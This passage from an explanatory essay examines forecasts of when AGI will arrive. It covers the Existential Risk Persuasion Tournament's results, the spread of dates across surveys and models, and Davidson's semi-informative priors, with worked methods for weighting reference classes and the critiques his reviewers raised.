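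The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions) made forecasts, discussed their reasons in teams and revised their answers.

Some of the questions have since been resolved. The table shows the median probabilities that the institute published in 2025 for results that had occurred. The first three rows cover scores reached by mid-2025.

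| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But better language models probably explain all four. If the results count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 4, which is the ratio for the olympiad question alone.

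The superforecasters' median date for an olympiad gold was 2035, or 13 years away, and the experts' was 2030, or 8 years away. It took about 3 years. The two groups' medians for advanced AI were 2060 and 2046. If each group overestimated the wait for advanced AI by the same factor as its wait for the olympiad gold, both corrected medians would be about 2031.

The agreement is striking, but the calculation relies on the most surprising result in the table. It also assumes that the forecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress in general, when they may instead have overestimated how much general ability a gold medal requires. Someone who thought in 2022 that a gold medal would mean AGI was close has since learned that a system can reach that standard and still fail at ordinary work. For that person, the medal's early arrival is partly evidence that olympiad problems are easier for AI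 than they look.

A forecaster who had predicted all four results correctly would still need a separate theory of how benchmark scores relate to AGI. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-run questions and views of long-run risk, so selecting the most accurate participants would not settle the disagreement either. The results do weaken some teams' argument that AGI was probably far off because earlier forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Those earlier forecasts mostly predicted too much progress too soon, whereas the forecasts on these four questions predicted too little.

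### What the tournament forecast

The 2060 and 2046 dates refer to something narrower than AGI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with a questioner trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. A system could do all of this and still be unable to do most office jobs.

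The forecasters were also very uncertain. The 90 percent interval ran from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts, only nine of whom answered the question. Under the 30 percent rule, the superforecasters would be right if advanced AI arrived between about 2049 and 2071, and the experts if it arrived between 2039 and 2053. Both groups would be right if it arrived in 2051, so comparing only their medians overstates their disagreement.

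The organisers could not wait decades to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This encourages people to think carefully about the evidence others will find persuasive, but it can also lead them to agree without being accurate. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38 percent during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts rose by 35 percent.

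Answers to a survey after the tournament were hard to reconcile with one another. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8 percent that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, but only 3 percent that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be smaller, because that period includes the years up to 2070. The AI experts gave 15 percent by 2070 and 5 percent by 2100. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. This is well below the 50 percent chance of advanced AI they had given for 2060, though this definition of AGI is much more demanding.

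### Dates and definitions

Forecasts published since then mostly give earlier dates, but they use several definitions. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computation were in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, estimates for a weaker and a stronger version of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Epoch AI calculated a date of 2043 from a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters selected for their strong records.

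| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | One system passes the tournament's four tests | 2060 |
| AI experts, 2022 | One system passes the tournament's four tests | 2046 |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | AI passes a Turing test against a top-5-percent human who can consult experts | 2043 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
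| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI passes a list of set tests, including robotics in the stronger version | About 2030 |
| Some AI company leaders, early 2026 | AGI by their own definitions | 2027 to 2030 |

Davidson's definition of AGI is closest to the researchers' first question, because both require broad ability at no greater cost than a person. But the researchers' question covers every task, including physical ones, while Davidson's definition covers only cognitive work, so his AGI could arrive earlier for that reason alone. The 2047 date also comes from answers the researchers gave in 2023, although Sarma and colleagues describe the survey as the most recent large one.

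The researchers' two answers are 69 years apart, which is hard to justify because the questions seem nearly the same. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time needed to deploy technology, but the survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it.

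Their answers also change quickly. The survey a year earlier produced medians that were 13 years later for the first question and 48 years later for the second. Rewording the same question can also move the date by 10 to 15 years. Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, which makes the shift more credible than any one of the dates. But these sources are not independent, because forecasters read the same news and often one another's forecasts.

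### Outside-view and inside-view models

Epoch AI compared the main models of AI timelines, using figures from 2022 and 2023, and found that outside-view models gave later dates than inside-view ones. Its staff also weighted each model by how trustworthy they thought it was.

| Model | View | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Inside | 8% | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
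| Simulating a whole human brain | Inside | 1% | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Davidson's model | Outside | 6% | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Past changes in economic growth | Outside | 3% | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Counting the insights that AI needs | Outside | 4% | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |

Some of the models forecast AGI and others transformative AI. Much of the difference in their medians comes from the probability they assign to AGI taking several centuries. Outside-view models give substantial weight to unforeseen breakthroughs, while inside-view models mostly extrapolate inputs that researchers already understand. The staff disagreed about which models to trust. One gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and Davidson's 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50.

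The absence of AGI so far provides almost no evidence about which kind of model is better. Davidson's model gives a 94 percent chance that AGI will not arrive by 2030, and Cotra's gives 92 percent, so that outcome would favour Davidson's model by a factor of only 1.02. If AGI has not arrived by 2050, the factor would be about 1.7.

Progress since 2021 is stronger evidence, but Davidson deliberately left such evidence out of his model. The progress is therefore a strong argument against treating an outside-view model as a complete forecast, but a much weaker one against using it as a starting point.

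The model that counts insights assumes that important discoveries will keep arriving at the steady pace they have kept since 1945, and it estimates what share of the discoveries needed for AGI researchers have already made. It does not include increases in computation, although much of the recent progress came with large ones. If more computation can replace some of the missing insights, the model's median forecast of after the year 3000 is far too late.

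The inside-view models have also been wrong in some respects. Cotra's model underestimated the growth of effective computation, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Both the error and the revision point towards earlier dates, which makes the still later dates of the outside-view models look worse. However, a higher estimate of the computation AGI needs would make her date later again.

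Forecasts based on personal judgment usually gave earlier dates than the models did. Epoch's weighted combination gave a median of 2045 for these forecasts and 2089 for the models. The earlier dates are not independent support for the inside view, because the forecasters were often relying on it. Samotsvety moved its dates earlier in large part because its members had shifted away from outside-view models.

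Inside-view models make more predictions that people can check before AGI arrives, such as how much computation developers will buy and how quickly algorithms will improve. Most outside-view models predict little except the arrival date, so people have had fewer chances to find errors in them.

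## Combining constraints that are only suggestive

None of the seven bodies of evidence combines good data with a close resemblance to AGI. The table lists the main weakness of each in data and in relevance, along with any constraint a forecaster can draw from it.

| Body of evidence | Main flaw in the data | Main doubt about relevance | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures | Mostly famous conjectures, with too few young ones | A proof is one precise goal, and AGI may need many hard ideas | First-trial probability of about 1/170 |
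| Ambitious technologies | No failures, and end points chosen afterwards | AGI may be harder than the examples | Above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative developments | Two events at most, over badly recorded millennia | Impact is only loosely related to difficulty | Below 1/130 |
| Technologies under development in 2020 | The expected number of successes is a guess | Most are less central to their fields than AGI is to AI | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 (aggressive) |
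| Cost curves | Only products that reached the market | Falling prices don't show when someone will invent something new | A date, if the forecaster assumes how much computation AGI needs |
| Measured progress in AI | Too few long tasks to test the best systems | Nobody knows what level would amount to AGI | A date, if the forecaster assumes what level is enough |
| Past forecasts | Few scored forecasts beyond twenty years | Nobody can yet score most forecasts of AGI | A reason to give a wide range of dates |

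The last three give no first-trial probability, so a forecaster can't average them with the others. They are more useful afterwards, for adjusting the forecast that the historical classes imply.

### How Davidson reached 1/300

Davidson favoured a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 and leaned towards the higher end. If he had to pick a number, he would choose about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He reached this answer by judgment, but comparing it with the constraints shows roughly how he treated them.

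Taken literally, the bounds other than the aggressive one give a range of 1/3000 to 1/130. Davidson's range starts higher because he thought the true value was probably above 1/1000. It also ends higher, so he was willing to go slightly above the bound of 1/130.

If his factor of three in either direction applies to the bound of 1/130, the true bound could be anywhere from 1/43 to 1/390. A bound of 1/43 excludes nothing he took seriously, but 1/390 excludes his own central value. A suggestive bound of 1/130 is therefore a reason to prefer lower values, though a forecaster with a good reason to go higher can still do so.

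Davidson chose four classes from which he could derive a constraint that seemed at all meaningful, and did not claim they were the most relevant ones. He tried to include some that would push the answer up and some that would push it down. Including both makes it harder to pick only convenient comparisons, though it requires some idea of which answers are high or low.

He also sometimes worked backwards. If an input gave a probability of AGI that seemed unreasonable, he took that as a reason to change the input, aiming for what he called a reflective equilibrium between the two. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but because he used his intuitions to set the inputs, the forecast's agreement with those intuitions is not independent support for it.

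### Weighting by both kinds of error

A formula would make the judgments easier to inspect but wouldn't remove them, because even a plain average requires a choice of scale. Davidson's three values for ambitious technologies are 1/3000, 1/300 and 1/50. Averaging the probabilities gives 1/127, averaging the denominators gives 1/1117, and averaging the logarithms gives 1/356. The corresponding chances of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, are 7.8, 1.3 and 3.7 percent. These span most of Davidson's range, even though the evidence is the same in each case.

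Logarithms suit this problem best, because the uncertainty is about multiples. On a logarithmic scale, being three times too high is as large an error as being three times too low. So let x be log10(1/first-trial probability), which is 2.23 for conjectures and 2.48 for the conservative estimate from ambitious technologies. Each class then gets the weight

w = 1/(sampling variance + mismatch variance).

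These are again the errors from having too few cases and from having cases that differ from AGI. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the x values. If the errors of the two classes are independent, its standard deviation is 1/√(w₁ + w₂).

The errors in this example are invented. An error of 0.3 on this scale is a factor of 2, and an error of 0.7 is a factor of 5.

| Class | x | Sampling error | Mismatch error | Total variance | Share of the weight |
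|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 2.23 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.4925 | 34% |
| Ambitious technologies | 2.48 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 66% |

The combined x is about 2.40, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/250. Its standard deviation is 0.41, so first-trial probabilities within two standard deviations run from roughly 1/1600 to 1/40. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.9 percent at the central estimate, 1 percent at the low end of the range and 13 percent at the high end.

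Perfect data on conjectures, with no sampling error, would leave the estimate at about 1/250 and its range practically unchanged. Perfect data on ambitious technologies would help more, but the range would still run from about 1/1300 to 1/53. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how closely AGI resembles either class, which historical research on the classes themselves would not settle.

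The formula can't include bounds, but a forecaster can apply one afterwards. Treating 1/130 as a strict limit would remove about a quarter of the probability in the example and move the middle of what remains to about 1/330. That is close to Davidson's central value, but the errors in the example are invented, so the closeness isn't evidence that he was right.

If the range describes uncertainty about the true yearly chance of AGI, the first-trial probability should be the average of the possible chances. That average is about 1/160 rather than 1/250, because high values raise it more than low values reduce it. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 6.7 percent. A forecaster who thinks each class directly suggests a first-trial probability can keep 1/250.

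A more serious weakness is that the width of the range doesn't depend on whether the classes agree. If the conjectures class had given 1/17,000 instead of 1/170, the formula would produce a very different estimate with the same standard deviation. That disagreement should make us less sure of both classes. Here the classes agree closely, but Davidson reached 1/300 partly by dividing by three and checking the result against his intuition, so the agreement is weak evidence.

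### Old data in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a new trial has few control patients and older trials have many. The older patients may have been sicker or had worse care, so pooling everyone could bias the result, but ignoring the older patients wastes information. In 1976 Stuart Pocock proposed treating the difference between old and new controls as a random error with its own variance, which is the mismatch variance in the formula.

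Another method is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. The statistician raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. If each trial either succeeds or fails, *s* successes in *T* old trials then count as *a* × *s* successes in *a* × *T* trials. With *a* = 0.2, for example, 100 old patients count as 20. Their success rate stays the same, but they have less influence on the result.

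Davidson's virtual successes can serve the same purpose. In the earlier example, 11 projects succeeded after an assumed average of 75 years each. At full strength, they count as 11 virtual successes in 825 years of work, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/75. Setting a = 1/11 reduces them to one virtual success in 75 years. This leaves the first-trial probability unchanged, but the estimate falls faster after failures. Seventy years without AGI lower it to 1/81 at full strength and to 1/145 after discounting.

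This also shows why a long list of conjectures doesn't justify much confidence about AGI. Hisano and Sornette's data include 60 solved conjectures, so each has to count as a sixtieth of a success for them to add up to one virtual success. With ten times as many conjectures and the same doubts about their relevance, each would have to count for a tenth as much.

Davidson credits Hájek and the philosopher Jeremy Strasser with the idea of using fewer virtual successes when the reference classes disagree. The next table shows how much uncertainty about the yearly chance of AGI each number of virtual successes implies, measured by the same logarithmic standard deviation as in the weighting example.

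| Virtual successes | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9 |

The standard deviation of 0.41 in the invented example corresponds to about 1.6 virtual successes. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1, so he was less confident than the example suggests. If the classes disagreed more, a forecaster could use a row further down the table.

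The medical case is much easier in one respect, because the new trial usually has some control patients of its own. The statistician can compare them with the old ones and discount the old data more heavily if the two groups differ. AI research provides only a run of 64 years without AGI, which had a 61 percent chance of happening if the first-trial probability was 1/100 and a 94 percent chance if it was 1/1000. Those chances are far too close to show how much to discount each class.

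### When weak arguments add up

Davidson hoped that several weak arguments would together narrow the range. Whether they do depends mostly on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster has several classes, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4. The table shows the typical error of their average, as a factor, when the errors are independent and when half of each class's variance comes from an error they all share.

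| Number of classes | Independent errors | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Four poor reference classes are as good as one fairly good class if their errors are independent. But if the classes share a large error, using four helps only a little, and adding twelve more hardly helps at all.

The sampling errors of Davidson's classes are probably close to independent. A mistake in a Wikipedia article about a conjecture is unrelated to a mistake about the output of ancient economies. But most of the uncertainty comes from mismatch, much of which the classes share. In nearly all their cases, people did the research. If AI makes research five times as fast in the 2030s, rates from all of these classes will be too low for that decade by about the same factor, and averaging them won't correct the error.

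Other shared errors point the opposite way. The lists of conjectures and ambitious technologies both favour things that people remember, which are often successes. Davidson also interpreted all four classes himself, so if he is generally too hopeful or too cautious about research, this probably affected his allowance for missing failures, his count of transformative developments and his guess about the number of breakthroughs by 2030.

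A reference class that is unlike the ones already in use is more useful than its quality alone would suggest, because its errors are likely to be different. Another list of famous inventions would repeat the errors of the existing one, while a record of every project that a government agency funded in the 1950s, with its stated goal and its result, would have different flaws.

### Letting the weights change

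A forecaster can keep several versions of the model and weight each one, instead of averaging first-trial probabilities. Davidson did this for his different kinds of trial. He had to decide whether to lower the weight of versions that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely. At first he thought fixed weights might be better, but he concluded that they lead to contradictions.

He illustrates this with a red button. Alex thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the button can never make a sound, and a 50 percent chance that each press has a 50 percent chance of making one. Alex therefore gives the first press a 25 percent chance of making a sound. If he never changes the weights, he gives the second and third presses 25 percent too, even after silence. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. But Alex believes there is a 50 percent chance that the button never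 works, so three silent presses must be at least that likely. Because of this inconsistency, someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he would accept and be certain to lose money on.

The correction is to give more weight to whichever version made the absence of AGI so far less surprising. This usually changes AGI forecasts little. In one test, Davidson gave equal weight to counting calendar years and counting researcher-years, and updating the weights lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.1 to 5.9 percent. Updating mattered much more for an aggressive version that equated each doubling of computation with a doubling of research. That version's weight fell from 50 to 23 percent, and the combined forecast fell from 13 to 8.3 percent.

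The same applies to first-trial probabilities. Equal weights in 1956 on 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000 give a 4.9 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the weights stay fixed, and 4.3 percent if they are updated on the 64 years of failure that followed. The update shifts weight towards the lower values, but only slowly.

### One probability or several

Three academic reviews accompany the report. The reviewers read a draft with a central estimate of about 7 percent, and none thought the estimate was obviously too high or too low. They were more concerned about what such a number could mean.

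Hájek and Strasser objected to a figure of 7.3 percent in the draft. They thought the decimal place hid a vague question and many arbitrary choices, and they wanted a wider range. They also raised the stronger possibility that evidence this poor doesn't justify any precise probability. On that view, a range of 1 to 18 percent is itself the forecaster's belief, rather than a list of acceptable answers to choose from.

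Davidson partly accepts the point about precision. His published report often gives two significant figures so that readers can compare results, but says only one is meaningful. He still kept a single central estimate, which someone who takes the stronger view would reject. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues more generally for indeterminate beliefs when the information doesn't warrant a definite probability. But people still have to act. If a plan is worthwhile only when the chance of AGI exceeds 5 percent, a range from 1 to 18 percent doesn't settle whether to pursue it without some further rule.

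Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, suggested such a rule. He would keep a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and choose the action with the smallest weighted regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from the best available action. He objected that a single probability can't distinguish a coin we know is fair from a coin about which we know nothing. His major concern, though, was that the chance of AGI by 2036 is not very interesting in itself, and that the report did not consider how people should use such estimates to make decisions. He called the report the most serious attempt to forecast AGI he had seen, but he wouldn't bet on its conclusions.

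In his response to the review, Davidson used a toy example about investing in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose there are five equally weighted models, four implying that AGI is far away and one that it is near. The average payoff is 3/5 from investing and 1 from not investing, so someone maximising the expected payoff doesn't invest. But the regret from not investing is 2 if the lone model is right, whereas the regret from investing is only 1 if the others are right, so minimising the worst regret favours investing. Once the lone model has less than half the weight of each of the others, the weighted regret from not investing falls below 1, and Halpern's rule favours not investing, as maximising the expected payoff does.

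So a single probability loses information about how an unknown coin differs from a fair one, at least for people who use a rule like Halpern's. Virtual successes preserve part of that information, because the two beliefs respond differently to evidence even though both start at 1/2. After ten heads in a row, someone who started with Laplace's rule gives the unknown coin an 11/12 chance of another head, while the fair coin's chance stays at 1/2. But before any evidence arrives, the two beliefs still lead to the same decisions, and Halpern thought they should lead to different ones.

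Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of what people could do and how much it would help. He also agreed with Halpern that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of. For instance, a government might turn against AI research or attack a country that seemed close to AGI. Adding a few more reference classes wouldn't cover these possibilities, because they are events that could change the rate in future.

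### Whether the model has the right shape

In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson raised a more technical worry, that the model abstracts from too many important details. If the true distribution of arrival dates is concentrated around some distant year, a curve that is highest at the start and then falls will be most wrong about the earliest dates. He would therefore trust such a model more for the median date than for a small chance of early arrival, such as the chance of AGI by 2036.

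Davidson argues that a different shape would change the forecast by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI is. Whether he is right depends on which of those views the forecaster keeps. The table compares his model with two lumps that are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. About two thirds of the broad lump lies within a factor of 2.7 of its median, and the same share of the narrow one lies within a factor of 1.6. The figures in the table are chances of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020.

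| Shape of the belief in 1956 | Median wait fixed at 299 years | Chance in the first century fixed at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Broad lump | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Narrow lump | 0.3% | 7.7% |

Davidson's factor of two holds for both lumps if the chance of success in the first century stays the same, but if the median stays the same instead, a narrow lump leaves almost no chance of AGI by 2036. He would say that nobody in 1956 could reasonably have been so sure that AGI was two to five centuries away, and that seems right. Still, his data on durations mostly describe typical waits, and he had to rely on judgment to estimate the chance of success in the first few decades.

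A harsher critic, responding to Epoch AI's explanation of the model, could accept treating AI research as a series of trials. But the critic thought it made no sense to speak of a clear first trial whose probability affects all the later ones, and therefore called the model "useless" rather than even semi-informative.

Davidson has a good answer to part of this, because his model doesn't really need trials. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it is equivalent to believing in 1956 that AGI had a 299/(299 + n) chance of taking more than n years. Someone can accept or reject that belief without treating 1957 as an attempt that might have worked. For people who think the chance in the early years was practically zero, he suggests starting the count later, such as in 1966, or using a model in which AGI requires several achievements.

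But this answers only the objection to the trials. Changing the description doesn't help if the critic means that nobody in 1956 had any basis for preferring 299 years to 30 or 3,000. The reference classes are the only basis available for choosing among these numbers, so the model is as informative as they are.

### Choosing the classes in the first place

Davidson's reviewers suggested reference classes based on very hard ancient ambitions, the time from a technology's inception to its realisation, and hard business problems. Two other suggestions would change the question by equating AGI with the automation of 90 percent of today's jobs or with some milestone in the size of the world economy. Davidson did not know what first-trial probabilities these would imply.

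The class based on inception and realisation shows how hard it would be to find out. In its example for computers, the wait from Babbage to Turing was about a century. If a forecaster expected AGI to have the same median wait, the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, would be 8.9 percent. The example for flight runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Counting from around 400 BC, that wait was about 2,300 years, which lowers the chance to 0.7 percent. The two waits differ by a factor of 23, whereas the ends of Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability differ by a factor of ten.

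Halpern also considered conjectures more informative than Davidson did. He agreed that solving one is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, but thought the data were relevant to how often breakthroughs occur. A reader who shares that view could reduce the mismatch error for conjectures in the weighting example from 0.7 to 0.4. This would raise the estimate from 1/250 to about 1/213 and the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, so the disagreement hardly affects the forecast.

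Many disputes are harder to resolve. One person compares AGI with technologies that serious fields set out to build, and another compares it with confident predictions that the world was about to change, nearly all of which failed. Each thinks the other has chosen the wrong class, a dispute forecasters sometimes call reference class tennis. The historical record can't settle their argument until they find some other way to agree on which part of it to use.

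*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the related complaint that estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI lack a reference class. It objects to using those estimates in public policy, not to forecasting in general. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a somewhat different problem, because there are plenty of candidate classes and no agreed way to choose among them.

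Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the term "outside view" made such arguments worse. In his 2021 post *Taboo "Outside View"*, he complained that people had stretched it beyond reference classes to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, drawing analogies, correcting for bias and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't show that all these other methods do. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

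The advice applies well here. Flyvbjerg's evidence about roads and railways supports counting what happened in many similar cases. A list of ten inventions that one person chose is much closer to an analogy, and METR's doubling times are a trend. Both may still be useful, but Flyvbjerg's evidence doesn't show that either is reliable. Naming the method also makes it easier to ask how often it has worked.

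Before debating a choice, it helps to calculate how much it changes the forecast. Relying entirely on the conjecture rate of 1/170 gives a 6.4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and relying entirely on 1/300 gives 4.2 percent. Few decisions depend on that difference. If the reference class includes ambitions that took two thousand years, the forecast can fall below 1 percent, so whether to include them deserves far more argument.

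### When direct evidence should override the prior

All these methods produce a starting belief, or prior, which Davidson expected forecasters to revise using the details of the case. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is

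10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 = 2.6 percent.

The estimated chance would be the same if AI research had stalled in 1970, because an AI system that can prove a famous theorem and one that can barely write a sentence both count as failures to build AGI. Counting researcher-years, with Davidson's growth rate of 11 percent, raises the chance to about 5 percent, but that also leaves out what the researchers achieved.

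To account for what they achieved, a forecaster can again multiply the prior odds by a ratio: the probability of the observed progress if AGI arrives by 2036, divided by its probability if AGI doesn't. The table shows the result for ratios of 10 and 100.

| First-trial probability | Prior for 2027–2036 | Progress 10 times as likely | Progress 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |
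| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 86% |

The prior still matters in the last column, but much less than the choice between the columns. A forecaster can't set the ratio higher than one divided by the chance of seeing this much progress in a world where AGI does not arrive by 2036. Someone who puts that chance at one in five can multiply the odds by at most 5, which turns 2.6 percent into 12 percent. To reach an even chance of AGI by 2036 from the 1/300 prior, they would have to put that chance below about one in 37.

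This gives people who disagree something specific to argue about. A sceptic can say that impressive results in mathematics and programming were always likely to come decades before AGI, because computers can check the answers. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that the same systems also improved at many other things, and that hardly anyone who thought AGI was far away predicted this. Better historical data on conjectures or steam engines would not settle this disagreement.

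Direct evidence can also lower the forecast. In 2021 Davidson pointed out that AI systems were nowhere near able to run a company, write a novel, be a good parent or conduct scientific research, and he took this as a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive within a few years. The right amount of doubt depended on the size of the gap, how quickly AI was closing it, how steady that progress would be, and how confident the forecaster was about all three. By late 2026 scientific research was a much weaker example, though running a company was still a reasonable one. A forecaster who is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2030 should give those years no probability, whatever the prior implies.

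Direct evidence should almost entirely replace the prior when it concerns steps whose difficulty people understand. Someone watching builders finish a power station doesn't need the average duration of research programmes to guess when it will open. AGI is not like this yet, because people can measure many of the steps already taken but disagree about which remain.

Forecasters who combine suggestive evidence risk counting the same progress several times. Time horizons, benchmark scores, expert surveys and prediction markets all respond to the same new AI systems. Suppose five such pieces of evidence would each triple the odds of AGI by 2036 on their own. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the chance from 2.6 to 87 percent. If all five reflected a single development, the odds would only triple, and the chance would be 7.5 percent.
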